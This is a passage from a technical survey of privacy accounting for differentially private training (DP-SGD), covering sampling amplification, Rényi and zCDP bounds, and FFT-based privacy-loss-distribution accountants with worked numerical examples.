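DP-SGD draws its batches at random, so an accountant that works with pairs also needs a rule for sampling. Suppose that a step is (ε, δ)-private for the records in its batch, and that each record enters the batch independently with probability q. With respect to the whole dataset, the step is then (ε′, δ′)-private, where

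ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

The proof is short under add-or-remove adjacency. Let p be the probability of some set of outputs when the record is absent from the data. When the record is in the data, it misses the batch with probability 1 − q, and the probability of those outputs is still p. If it enters the batch, their probability is at most e^ε · p + δ. The weighted average of the two is at most (1 − q + qe^ε)p + qδ, which is the rule. The other direction takes a similar calculation. Steinke also gives an example, based on randomized response, that attains the bound, so this formula too is the best possible for (ε, δ) pairs.

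When ε is small, ε′ is close to qε, and sampling 1% of the data reduces ε almost a hundredfold. The benefit shrinks quickly as ε grows, because the rule acts on e^ε:

| ε before sampling | ε′ at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00105 |
| 1 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 5.4 |

Private training often falls in the lower half of this table. For example, take a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 1, q = 0.01 and a total δ of 10⁻⁵. Each step can have a δ of at most 10⁻⁹ after sampling, which means 10⁻⁷ before sampling. At that δ, the exact Gaussian curve gives ε ≈ 5.3, and sampling reduces this to about 1.1, less than a fivefold reduction. Over 10,000 steps, even the optimal theorem gives an ε of about 6,000, while the true ε for this run is below 10.

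The far tail is again the cause. Nearly all of a step's loss distribution consists of small losses, which sampling reduces by a factor of about 100, but the (ε, δ) pair describes the step by a rare, large loss, which sampling reduces much less. When each step's ε is small, Steinke's comparison gives a total ε of order q√T · ln(T/δ)/σ for working with pairs and of order q√(T · ln(1/δ))/σ for working with the loss distribution directly.

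### Where a pair is enough

For some mechanisms, an (ε, δ) pair describes the privacy loss completely. One example from Kairouz and colleagues is a count published with geometric noise, a whole-number version of Laplace noise. Moving the true count by 1 multiplies the probability of every output by exactly e^ε₀ or e^(−ε₀), so the loss is always +ε₀ or −ε₀, just as in randomized response. The optimal composition theorem is exact for T such counts if one record can change all of them. A pair describes the loss from Laplace noise almost completely. Kairouz and colleagues show, using only pairs, that Laplace noise of variance 8T ln(e + ε/δ)/ε² per answer meets a total budget of (ε, δ) for ε up to 0.9. Their direct analysis of Gaussian noise gives the same variance.

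In other cases, only the (ε, δ) pairs are known. Suppose two companies train models on the same medical records and publish just their budgets, (2, 10⁻⁶) and (3, 10⁻⁶). A patient can add them to get a combined budget of (5, 2 × 10⁻⁶), and with so few terms, a more elaborate theorem would hardly improve on this. The same applies to a software component whose documentation gives only an (ε, δ) pair.

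In some algorithms, δ is a real chance of failure. Some methods first test whether an answer is stable, meaning that it would stay the same if a few records changed, and publish it with little or no noise if it passes. Bun and Steinke show that such methods are incompatible with zCDP, a definition that bounds all the Rényi divergences of a mechanism with a single number. Under zCDP, the dataset size required for an accurate histogram with k possible categories grows like √(ln k), while under (ε, δ)-differential privacy it need not depend on k. Composition theorems for (ε, δ) pairs apply to these algorithms without modification.

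Proofs need formulas as well, since a theorem about a new algorithm has to hold for every T, ε and δ and not only for the values someone has entered into a program. Kairouz and colleagues give a recipe for this purpose. To keep T parts of an algorithm within a total of (ε, δ), for ε up to 0.9, give each part

ε₀ = ε/(2√(T ln(e + ε/δ))) and δ₀ = δ/(2T).

For ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 parts, the recipe allows an ε₀ of about 0.00076. Basic composition would allow 0.00005.

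The formulas also provide a quick check on software. A lossless accountant starts from more information than an (ε, δ) pair, so for the same steps and total δ, its ε should never exceed the one from the optimal composition theorem, apart from a small numerical error. If it does, the settings are probably wrong or the numerical approximation is too coarse.

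## Rényi accounting: adding moments instead of pairs

Composing (ε, δ) pairs bounds the tail of the privacy loss L twice, while Rényi accounting bounds it only once, at the end. Until then, Rényi accounting works with averages of e^(tL), which Steinke's proof of advanced composition also uses. That proof bounds the average using only ε₀, whereas a Rényi accountant computes it from the noise that the training run adds.

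### The divergence of order α

For two distributions P and Q and a number α > 1, called the order, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(y)/Q(y))^α], with y drawn from Q.

Drawing y from P instead uses up one factor of the ratio, which leaves an expression in the privacy loss L:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[e^((α−1)L)].

The Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises, because higher orders give more weight to rare, large losses. It approaches the average loss as α approaches 1, and the largest possible loss as α grows without limit. That largest loss is the ε of a guarantee with δ = 0.

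Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, turned this into a privacy definition. A mechanism is (α, r)-Rényi differentially private if D_α is at most r for every ordered pair of adjacent datasets. Mironov calls r as a function of α the mechanism's budget curve. For the Gaussian mechanism, the curve is the straight line α/(2σ²), which is unbounded, consistent with Gaussian noise giving no finite ε at δ = 0.

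### Why the divergences add

Suppose a first step outputs x and a second step, which may depend on x, outputs y. Under either dataset, the probability of both is the probability of x times the probability of y given x. The ratio inside the Rényi divergence is therefore the product of a factor for x and a factor for y given x.

We first average over y, holding x fixed. If the second step has divergence at most r₂ for every x, this average is at most e^((α−1)r₂). This bound does not depend on x, so it factors out of the remaining average over x, which is at most e^((α−1)r₁). Multiplying the two bounds, taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 shows that the total divergence is at most r₁ + r₂.

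This is Mironov's composition theorem, and it covers adaptive procedures such as DP-SGD. If an engineer changes the noise partway through training, the sum uses each step's own value. The sum is exact for Gaussian steps, so T steps with noise multiplier σ have the same curve, Tα/(2σ²), as a single step with multiplier σ/√T.

### One step of DP-SGD

With random batches, the divergence is harder to compute. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, first reduce the problem to one dimension. Under add-or-remove adjacency, the worst case is a record whose clipped gradient has the full length C. With lengths measured in units of C, the attacker has to distinguish N(0, σ²), the noise without the record, from the mixture (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(1, σ²). The divergence from the mixture to the plain Gaussian is at least as large as the reverse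 divergence, so an accountant needs to compute only the first.

At any output, the ratio of the mixture to the plain Gaussian is 1 − q plus q times the ratio of two bell curves. When α is a whole number, the binomial theorem expands the α-th power of this sum, and the k-th power of the bell-curve ratio has the average exp(k(k − 1)/(2σ²)). The one-step divergence, written R(α) here, is therefore

R(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ_k C(α, k) (1 − q)^(α−k) q^k exp(k(k − 1)/(2σ²)),

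with k running from 0 to α. For fractional orders, Mironov and colleagues replace the finite sum with a convergent series.

At order 2 the sum simplifies to 1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). With q = 0.01 and σ = 4, this gives R(2) ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, while the same step without sampling has a divergence of 0.0625. Sampling 1% of the data therefore cuts the divergence by a factor of almost 10,000, or roughly 1/q². Since ε grows roughly like the square root of the total divergence, sampling cuts ε by a factor of roughly 1/q. The sampling rule for pairs approaches that reduction only when ε is small before sampling.

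Mironov and colleagues also prove a bound without a sum, R(α) ≤ 2q²α/σ², which holds for q up to 1/5, σ of at least 4 and orders that are not too high. The bound shows how the divergence depends on the settings, but at order 10 in this example it is nearly four times the exact value, so accountants use the sum.

### From moments to a budget

After T steps the total divergence at order α is T·R(α). The simplest way to turn it into a budget uses Markov's inequality. If the average of e^((α−1)L) is known, the probability that L exceeds ε is at most that average divided by e^((α−1)ε). Setting this limit equal to δ gives

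ε = T·R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

A sharper version starts from the exact formula for δ, the average of (1 − e^(ε−L))₊. At every value of L, this quantity is at most

(1/α)(1 − 1/α)^(α−1) · e^((α−1)(L−ε)),

and the two are equal at just one value, L = ε + ln(α/(α − 1)). Averaging the larger expression and solving for ε gives

ε = T·R(α) + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(δα)/(α − 1).

Bok credits this conversion to a 2020 paper by Borja Balle and colleagues. Work on other private algorithms also uses it. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) trains linear models by adding noise to the training objective. It states the simple conversion but computes its reported budgets with sharper ones.

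Each order gives a valid budget, and the accountant reports the smallest. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the sharper conversion gives:

| Order α | T·R(α) | Remaining terms | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 10.13 | 10.19 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 3.09 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 1.21 | 1.47 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| 64 | 2.15 | 0.10 | 2.25 |

Low orders give little information about the tail, so a small δ adds a lot to ε. High orders describe the tail well but have a large divergence. The best whole-number order is 17, which gives an ε that also rounds to 1.04. Bok proved that ε as a function of α has a single minimum, so a program can find the best order by binary search instead of trying them all.

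### The moments accountant of 2016

Abadi and colleagues used this method before it had its present name. Their moments accountant tracks the logarithm of the average of e^(λL), where λ = α − 1. They computed it by numerical integration and found orders up to λ = 32 sufficient for their settings. They used the simple conversion to get a budget. For the run in the table, that conversion gives 1.26 at α = 20.

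They compared it with strong composition for a sampling rate of q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At this sampling rate, one epoch (a full pass through the data) takes 100 steps.

| Length of training | Strong composition | Moments accountant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs (10,000 steps) | 9.34 | 1.26 |
| 400 epochs (40,000 steps) | 24.22 | 2.55 |

Making the run four times longer doubles the moments figure, consistent with √T growth, and multiplies the other figure by 2.6. Moments accounting made it possible to train neural networks with single-digit privacy budgets. Abadi and colleagues reached 95% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy.

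Nobody would choose strong composition for DP-SGD today, and the sharper conversion has lowered the moments figure since that comparison was made. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) raised a different objection, that when a budget is computed numerically, it is hard to see how each training parameter affects it.

### One number for the whole curve

For Gaussian noise the budget curve is a straight line through the origin, so its slope describes it completely. Bun and Steinke built zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, on this observation. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if

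D_α ≤ ρα for every α > 1

and every ordered pair of adjacent datasets. The condition forces the privacy loss to have tails at least as light as those of a Gaussian with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The values of ρ add up under composition, and a Gaussian step has ρ = 1/(2σ²).

Putting the line ρα into the simple conversion and choosing the best α gives a formula that anyone can evaluate by hand:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

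The optimal theorem for pairs gave an ε of 34 for the 10,000 unsampled Gaussian steps with σ = 100. These steps have a total ρ of 0.5. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives ε ≈ 5.3 and the sharper conversion gives about 4.7, while the true value is 4.4.

zCDP doesn't work well for random batches, though, because the bound has to hold at every order. In the binomial sum, the term with k = α describes the case where the record is in the batch every time. Its probability factor q^α is tiny, but at high enough orders exp(α(α − 1)/(2σ²)) outgrows it. For q = 0.01 and σ = 4 this happens near order 150, and beyond it the divergence climbs towards the line for a step without sampling. The smallest ρ that works at all orders is then 1/(2σ²), the same as with no sampling at all. Mironov and colleagues go further and say that the sampled Gaussian does not satisfy zCDP. Rényi accountants avoid the difficulty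 by choosing the order, and so does truncated concentrated differential privacy, a variant that requires the straight-line bound only up to a stated order.

### What the conversion still loses

In the 10,000-step example, the total loss exceeds 5.3 with probability 8 × 10⁻⁷, but Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁵, even at the best order. The true δ at ε = 5.3 is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, so the simple conversion gives a δ that is 77 times too large.

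A Chernoff bound is Markov's inequality applied to an exponential. It replaces the quantity to be averaged with an exponential curve that lies above it nearly everywhere. The sharper conversion tightens the bound by using a lower curve, but that curve still touches the quantity at only one point. Each order gives a different curve, and taking the smallest ε over the orders uses only one of them.

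*Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (Riess, Gomez and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) derives the best possible rule for combining all the Rényi orders and shows that even this rule does not recover the exact answer.

Privacy can be described by the errors of an attacker who has to decide whether a record is in the data. A false alarm is a "yes" when the record is absent, and a miss is a "no" when it is present. The attacker's verdict is post-processing of the mechanism's output, so its Rényi divergence is no larger than the mechanism's. At each order, this bound rules out some combinations of false-alarm and miss rates as too low. The optimal rule for converting Rényi bounds into limits on these rates keeps only the combinations that every order allows. It includes orders from ½ to 1, which the usual definition omits, because leaving them out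 would make the result worse even for Gaussian noise.

Riess and colleagues prove that no rule can exclude more by constructing, for any point on the border of the allowed region, a mechanism that outputs only "yes" or "no" with exactly those error rates. This mechanism, a form of randomized response, satisfies all the Rényi bounds, so a stricter rule would wrongly exclude the mechanism's error rates.

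The optimal rule recovers the whole privacy curve of ordinary randomized response, but for a Gaussian mechanism with σ = 1 it still gives a weaker guarantee than the true one. The exact values of all the moments of the Gaussian's loss would determine its distribution, but the rule's input is only upper limits on the moments. A randomized response mechanism can stay within those limits and be easier to attack than the Gaussian at a particular false-alarm rate, so the rule has to allow for it. (ε, δ) pairs have the same problem more severely, because a single pair excludes far fewer mechanisms than a whole curve of limits does.

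Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, quantify the loss for zCDP. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if telling the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling apart two unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by μ. A Gaussian step has μ = 1/σ. If someone reports only the ρ of such a step, the best μ that this ρ guarantees is about 1.25 to 2 times the true value, depending on ρ. Randomized response again prevents a better result. For the 10,000-step example, μ goes from 1 to about 1.28. Converting each step to μ-GDP before composing gives about 1.25, and Chen and colleagues prove that this order is always tighter.

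### Losses without finite moments

Some mechanisms have no finite Rényi divergence to add. If an output can occur with a record but not without it, the loss at that output is infinite, and so is the average of e^((α−1)L) at every order, however rare the output. Leaky randomized response with any δ > 0 is an example. The divergence can also be infinite when the loss is always finite. If the loss exceeds x with a probability that shrinks only like 1/x², its mean is finite but all its exponential moments are infinite. Such a mechanism has a finite ε for every δ > 0, but a Rényi accountant cannot give a budget for it.

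Mironov considers this exclusion an advantage, because even a weak Rényi guarantee never permits a complete breach of privacy. *Lower Bounds for Rényi Differential Privacy in a Black-Box Setting* (2022) makes the same argument for the definition. But the definition also excludes useful algorithms, including those that test an answer's stability before publishing it.

Bun and Steinke fix this with approximate zCDP, which excludes an event of probability at most δ under each dataset and requires the bound ρα only for the remaining outputs. Any (ε, δ)-private mechanism satisfies this definition with ρ = ε²/2, so a single analysis can combine Gaussian steps with steps that have a real chance of failure. However, whoever does the analysis has to identify the excluded event and track its probability separately.

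DP-SGD needs no such repair. Its noise is Gaussian and its gradients are clipped, so every order has a finite divergence.

### Where the method remains useful

When a Rényi accountant and a lossless accountant start from the same pair of distributions, the lossless one gives an ε at least as small. Bok found settings with fixed-size batches where the two can start from different pairs and the Rényi bound is smaller. Engineers still use Rényi accountants, partly because they need little computation. The number of steps enters the formula only as a multiplier, so computing a budget for 300,000 steps takes no more work than for 1,000. An engineer can also store running totals for a few dozen orders and add to them after each step, even if the noise or batch size changes.

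Very small values of δ cause no trouble either. δ enters the calculation only through its logarithm, so no step has to resolve a probability that small. In the run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, reducing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises ε from 1.04 to 1.60 and moves the best order from 17 to 25.

Only Rényi analysis is practical for some algorithms. Riess and colleagues mention methods that keep a separate privacy budget for each individual and methods that account for trying many training configurations, both of which rely entirely on Rényi bounds. They also mention the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random from a list, favouring those with high scores. Its tightest analysis uses zCDP, and when a data release combines it with Gaussian noise, an analyst can add the two mechanisms' values of ρ.

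## Accounting with the privacy loss distribution

Where a Rényi accountant keeps only limits on the moments of the privacy loss, a lossless accountant keeps the whole distribution until the end, and then applies the exact formula for δ(ε). Ganesh (2024) sets out the procedure in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*. With the rounding that a computer needs, it goes as follows:

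1. Find two distributions at least as easy to tell apart as one training step's outputs on any two adjacent datasets.
2. Compute the distribution of the privacy loss for this pair.
3. Move the losses onto a grid of evenly spaced values and cut off the far tails.
4. Combine T copies of the result with a fast Fourier transform.
5. Compute δ(ε) from the combined distribution.

The accountant does all this twice, once for removing a record and once for adding one, and takes the larger δ.

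### One pair for all datasets

A privacy loss distribution describes one pair of output distributions, but the privacy guarantee has to hold for every pair of adjacent datasets. Sarwate and colleagues call the search for the worst pair of datasets the main difficulty in accounting by Fourier transform. A dominating pair makes this search unnecessary. Two distributions P and Q dominate a mechanism if, for every ε, positive or negative, their δ(ε) is at least as large as that of the mechanism's outputs on any two adjacent datasets. Yuqing Zhu, Jinshuo Dong and Yu-Xiang Wang, who defined the concept, showed that every mechanism has a dominating pair whose δ(ε) curve equals the mechanism's own. A looser dominating pair gives a larger but still valid privacy budget.

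For DP-SGD with independently drawn batches, the pair consists of the two distributions from the Rényi analysis. With lengths measured in units of the clipping bound C, they are:

- **Removing a record:** P = (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(1, σ²) and Q = N(0, σ²).
- **Adding a record:** P = N(0, σ²) and Q = (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(1, σ²).

To prove that this pair dominates a training step, Ganesh first holds the rest of the batch fixed. The other examples enter the batch with the same probabilities whether or not the record is in the data, so averaging over their draws cannot make the two datasets easier to tell apart than they are for the worst draw. Ganesh then subtracts the other examples' contribution from the noisy sum and divides by C. The result is noise centered at 0, except that when the record is in the data, the center is instead the record's clipped gradient with probability q. Since the noise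 is the same in every direction, only the length of that gradient matters, and the maximum length, 1, is the easiest to detect.

In some training runs, the noisy sums follow P and Q exactly. This happens when every example has a gradient of zero except one, whose gradient always has length C and the same direction. So if the attacker sees the result of every step, no accountant can give DP-SGD a lower privacy curve without assumptions about the data or the model.

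The same approach works for a group of k records, such as all the examples from one user. The number of these records in a batch follows a binomial distribution, so P or Q becomes a mixture of Gaussians centered at 0, 1, 2, …, k. The older method uses a general rule to convert a single-record guarantee of (ε, δ) into a group guarantee of (kε, ke^(kε)δ). For a run of 2,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and a target δ of 10⁻⁶, Ganesh found that Google's TensorFlow Privacy software returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, because the rule required a single-record δ too small for the software to handle.

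### The loss of one sampled step

For the removal pair, the privacy loss at an output y is

L(y) = ln(1 − q + q · e^((2y−1)/(2σ²))).

L rises with y, so each possible loss s comes from exactly one output,

y(s) = σ² · ln((e^s − 1 + q)/q) + 1/2.

Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019) derived both formulas in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*. Since y follows the mixture P, the probability of a loss of at most s is

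(1 − q)Φ(y(s)/σ) + qΦ((y(s) − 1)/σ).

A program can therefore compute the probability of any range of losses directly, without simulating the training. With σ = 1, sampling changes the losses as follows:

| Output y | Loss without sampling | Loss with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.004 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.64 |

Most outputs reveal almost nothing, but a few reveal much more. When a record is removed, the loss at each step cannot fall below ln(1 − q), about −0.01 here, but it has no upper limit. Adding a record instead flips the sign of the loss, so no single step can have a loss above about 0.01. Koskela and colleagues observe that removal generally gives the larger δ.

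### Why the losses add

Suppose that two steps have dominating pairs (P₁, Q₁) and (P₂, Q₂), and that their outputs x and y are independent. The likelihood ratio for both outputs together is

P₁(x)P₂(y) / (Q₁(x)Q₂(y)) = (P₁(x)/Q₁(x)) · (P₂(y)/Q₂(y)).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the total loss is L₁ + L₂. The two losses are independent, because x and y are. To find the probability of a total s, go through every way of splitting s into two losses:

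Pr[L₁ + L₂ = s] = Σ_t Pr[L₁ = t] · Pr[L₂ = s − t].

This operation is a convolution. For continuous losses, an integral over densities replaces the sum. The convolution gives the exact loss distribution of the combined pair, so the δ(ε) computed from it is also exact.

DP-SGD's steps are adaptive, but the convolution still gives a valid bound, provided that (P₂, Q₂) dominates the second step for every possible first output x. If the first step's loss at x is ℓ, the total loss exceeds ε only when the second step's loss exceeds ε − ℓ. The contribution of x to the total δ(ε) is therefore the probability of x times the second step's δ at ε − ℓ. Replacing the second step with (P₂, Q₂) cannot lower this contribution, provided that domination also holds for negative ε, since ε − ℓ may be negative. After the replacement, the second output no longer depends on x, so (P₁, Q₁) can replace the first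 step by the same argument with the steps exchanged. Repeating this covers any number of steps.

The argument requires the pairs to be fixed in advance. In *Connect the Dots*, Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues (2022) caution that the method does not cover an analyst who chooses the next mechanism after seeing earlier outputs. An engineer who decides before training to lower σ after 5,000 steps can use the method, but one who lowers σ because the model has stopped improving needs a different analysis.

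### Three rounds by hand

Randomized response is simple enough to do the whole calculation on paper. Suppose that each round gives the true answer with probability 3/4, so its loss is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for a true answer and −1.10 for a false one. After three rounds, the total loss exceeds 2 only if all three answers are true. This happens with probability 27/64 and gives a total of 3.30, so the exact δ at ε = 2 is

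(27/64) · (1 − e^(2−3.30)) ≈ 0.306.

Now put the losses on a coarse grid with a spacing of 0.5. Rounding up moves 1.10 to 1.5 and −1.10 to −1. After two rounds, the total is 3 with probability 9/16, 0.5 with probability 6/16, and −2 with probability 1/16. A third round can reach a total of 2 by adding −1 to 3 or 1.5 to 0.5, which has probability 9/64 + 18/64 = 27/64. The full result, with rounding down for comparison, is:

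| True answers | Probability | Exact total | Total, rounding up | Total, rounding down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27/64 | 3.30 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 27/64 | 1.10 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9/64 | −1.10 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| 0 | 1/64 | −3.30 | −3.0 | −4.5 |

At ε = 2, rounding the losses up gives δ ≈ 0.387 and rounding them down gives 0.267. The true value lies between them because δ(ε) never falls when losses increase. An accountant can safely report the upper value, and the gap between the two is the most that rounding could have added to it. With a grid spacing of 0.01, the two values are 0.307 and 0.303.

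### Thousands of steps

Combining two distributions on n grid points by direct convolution takes about n² multiplications, or a trillion for a million points. A fast Fourier transform (FFT) reduces this to the order of n log n, about 20 million.

It works because convolving distributions is the same as multiplying polynomials. In the example above, write each probability as the coefficient of a power of x, where the exponent is the loss divided by the grid spacing. One round is then (3/4)x³ + (1/4)x⁻², and three rounds are

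((3/4)x³ + (1/4)x⁻²)³ = (27/64)x⁹ + (27/64)x⁴ + (9/64)x⁻¹ + (1/64)x⁻⁶,

which matches the column for rounding up. The FFT evaluates the one-round polynomial at n points on a circle in the complex plane. The accountant raises each value to the power T, and the inverse transform recovers the coefficients. For a given grid, 100,000 steps therefore cost about as much as ten. If the noise changes partway through training, the accountant transforms one distribution for each setting, raises each to its own number of steps, and multiplies the results.

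The grid must be finite, and truncating it at −W and W causes two more errors. A single step may have a loss that is above W or infinite. To keep the bound valid, the accountant treats every such loss as infinite and counts its full probability towards δ. If that probability is p per step, this adds 1 − (1 − p)^T to δ over T steps, or about 10⁻⁸ for p = 10⁻¹² and T = 10,000.

The other error comes from the FFT, which treats the grid as a circle, so a total that goes past W reappears near −W. In the example, a grid that ends at 4 would record the total of 4.5 as −3.5. The calculated δ at ε = 2 would then be zero, which understates the privacy loss. Koskela and colleagues show the effect in a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 1.5 and ε = 1. They calculate a δ of 0.0422 for W = 2, 0.04960 for W = 4, and values that agree to eight decimal places for W = 6 and above.

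An accountant can bound this error before running the FFT. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) does so with the moments of the loss, which limit the probability that the total loss falls outside the grid. Rényi accountants use the same Chernoff bound to compute their budgets, but here it controls only a correction, which the user can make as small as they like by widening the grid. Adding the correction to δ keeps the result a strict upper bound.

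They also bound the rounding error. Rounding up raises each loss by less than the grid spacing h, so the total of T losses rises by less than Th. The calculated δ is too large by at most Th times the probability that the true total reaches ε. They tested this on 20 answers with binomial noise at ε = 1. With 100,000 grid points the calculated δ was 2.379 × 10⁻⁵, and with 100 million it was 2.350 × 10⁻⁵.

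### How the accountants improved

Sebastian Meiser and Esfandiar Mohammadi started this line of work in 2018 with Privacy Buckets. Their program rounded privacy losses up to a grid and convolved their distributions directly. Convolving the result with itself doubled the number of steps covered, so 1,024 steps took ten convolutions, but each one was slow.

Koskela and colleagues replaced direct convolution with the FFT in a method they called the Fourier accountant. In their comparison at 4,096 steps, Privacy Buckets took much longer than their method. The first version of the Fourier accountant had no strict bound on the rounding error, which it estimated by doubling the number of grid points and measuring the change in δ. Koskela and Honkela later supplied strict bounds, but their version needed a very fine grid for long runs, because it rounded every loss in the same direction and the errors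 accumulated over T steps.

Gopi and colleagues dealt with this by making the errors cancel. Their accountant rounds each loss to the nearest grid point, then shifts the whole grid slightly to restore the original average loss. In the randomized response example, the losses of ±1.10 round to ±1, which lowers the average from 0.549 to 0.5. Shifting the grid by 0.049 restores the average and gives δ = 0.288 at ε = 2. This is closer to the true value of 0.306 than the results from rounding up or down, but it is an estimate, and we can't tell from the result alone whether it is too high or too low.

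The accountant therefore needs a separate error bound. The rounding errors of different steps are independent and have mean zero, so their sum over T steps grows like √T rather than T. For tolerances ε_err in ε and δ_err in δ, Gopi and colleagues prove that the true δ(ε) is at most δ_err above the estimate at ε − ε_err and at most δ_err below the estimate at ε + ε_err.

For 10,000 steps, an ε_err of 0.1 and a δ_err of 10⁻¹⁰, their formula allows a grid spacing of about 0.00028. Keeping the total shift below 0.1 with one-directional rounding would require a spacing of 0.00001. They also showed that the grid does not have to widen for longer runs, as long as the final ε stays moderate. Together these changes cut the running time for T identical steps from order T^1.5 to order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The running time also grows with √ln(1/δ_err) instead of in proportion to 1/δ_err.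 In their tests with q = 0.004 and σ = 0.8, the new method ran up to about 100 times faster than the older program at similar accuracy, and the older program became unstable beyond 2,000 steps.

Doroshenko and colleagues returned to strict upper bounds with a tighter rounding method. Connect the Dots computes the exact δ of one step at each grid point, plots these values against e^ε and joins them with straight lines. Since a privacy curve is convex in e^ε, the resulting curve is a valid upper bound, and it corresponds to a loss distribution supported entirely on the grid. They prove that no other upper bound on the same grid is lower at any ε. For lower bounds there is no single best choice, so they use a heuristic.

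The method splits the probability of each loss between the two neighbouring grid points instead of rounding it all up to the higher one. For the three rounds of randomized response with a spacing of 0.5, it gives the exact δ at ε = 2. At ε = 3.2, where the true δ is 0.039, it gives 0.080, while rounding up gives 0.307.

The better rounding lets an accountant use a much coarser grid. Doroshenko and colleagues tested this rounding on DP-SGD steps with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a spacing of 0.005, it was as accurate as rounding up in Google's software at a spacing of 0.000075, and it ran about 300 times faster. The accountant of Gopi and colleagues needed a spacing of 0.00075 to reach the same accuracy.

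All these grids must be fine enough for the loss of one step and wide enough for the total of all steps. In *Faster Privacy Accounting via Evolving Discretization*, Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2022) split these requirements between two grids. They first combine √T steps on a short, fine grid, then transfer the result to a wider, coarser grid and combine √T copies of it. Each stage needs only about T^(1/4) grid points, up to logarithms, compared with √T before. For 65,536 steps, that is 16 points against 256, up to similar constant factors. The measured speed-up was smaller, at 2.66 times for 65,536 sampled Gaussian steps with q = 0.2. With more stages, the running time grows only like a power of ln T, but they describe their analysis of this version as still too loose to be practical.

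### How much smaller the budget gets

Gopi and colleagues compared their accountant with Rényi accounting and a Gaussian approximation for DP-SGD with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, over runs of up to 2,000 steps. Their accountant's upper and lower bounds on ε nearly coincide. The ε from Rényi accounting is well above both bounds, and the ε from the Gaussian approximation, which treats the total loss as if it came from one Gaussian step, is well below them. The approximation overstates the run's privacy because sampling gives the loss a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian has.

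By a rough calculation for 2,000 steps, the true ε is about 0.8, while the Rényi formula gives about 1.9 and the approximation gives 0.4. The heavy tail also explains the high Rényi figure. At order 8, the total divergence is only 0.04, but converting it to ε adds 1.87. A higher order would reduce the amount added, but the divergence jumps to 0.73 at order 9, which makes the total ε larger.

The Rényi and privacy-loss-distribution methods give closer values of ε as the noise and the number of steps increase. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the sharper Rényi conversion gave ε = 1.04, while the lossless value is about 0.95. Koskela and colleagues also found that Rényi bounds are further from the true ε when a run has few steps.

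Gopi and colleagues point out that reducing ε from 2 to 1 can let an engineer train for four times as many epochs within the same privacy budget. The method also works for privacy losses with unbounded moments, such as those of DP-SGD-JL, a variant of DP-SGD that uses less memory.

### Software and running times

Feldman and Shenfeld (2026) describe FFT-based composition as the standard way to analyse DP-SGD. Google's dp-accounting library includes an FFT-based accountant, and Opacus and JAX-Privacy also offer lossless accountants. Microsoft has published the code of Gopi and colleagues.

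The calculation takes little time compared with training. With the spacing of 0.00028 from the 10,000-step example and a grid from −5 to 5, the FFT handles about 36,000 points and takes milliseconds on an ordinary computer. Rényi accounting takes even less computation, but the difference hardly matters for a single training run.

Speed matters when an accountant must repeat the calculation many times to find the right noise level, or when the sampling scheme is more complicated. Feldman and Shenfeld's *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* covers a scheme that uses each person's data in a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. The accountant for this scheme must add likelihood ratios instead of their logarithms, and these ratios range too widely for an evenly spaced grid. In a demanding case with thousands of inner compositions, the previous method typically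 needed more than an hour on one processor core to compute ε to within 0.05. Feldman and Shenfeld use a grid whose spacing doubles from one range to the next, together with the rounding from Connect the Dots. Their program computes the loss distribution in 0.012 seconds, and at the same noise level the bound on ε falls from 0.985 to 0.92.

Users can check how much the grid adds to ε. In *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, Cheng, Kim and Park (2026) study how much an image generator leaks about its data while it produces images. They report every privacy budget from the upper estimate and use the lower estimate to measure the grid's contribution.

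### Very small values of δ

Numerical accountants are less reliable when δ is extremely small. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the FFT spreads the resulting rounding errors over the whole grid. These errors don't matter at the centre of the distribution but can exceed the tiny probabilities in its tails. Gopi and colleagues found them negligible in the range of δ they were interested in.

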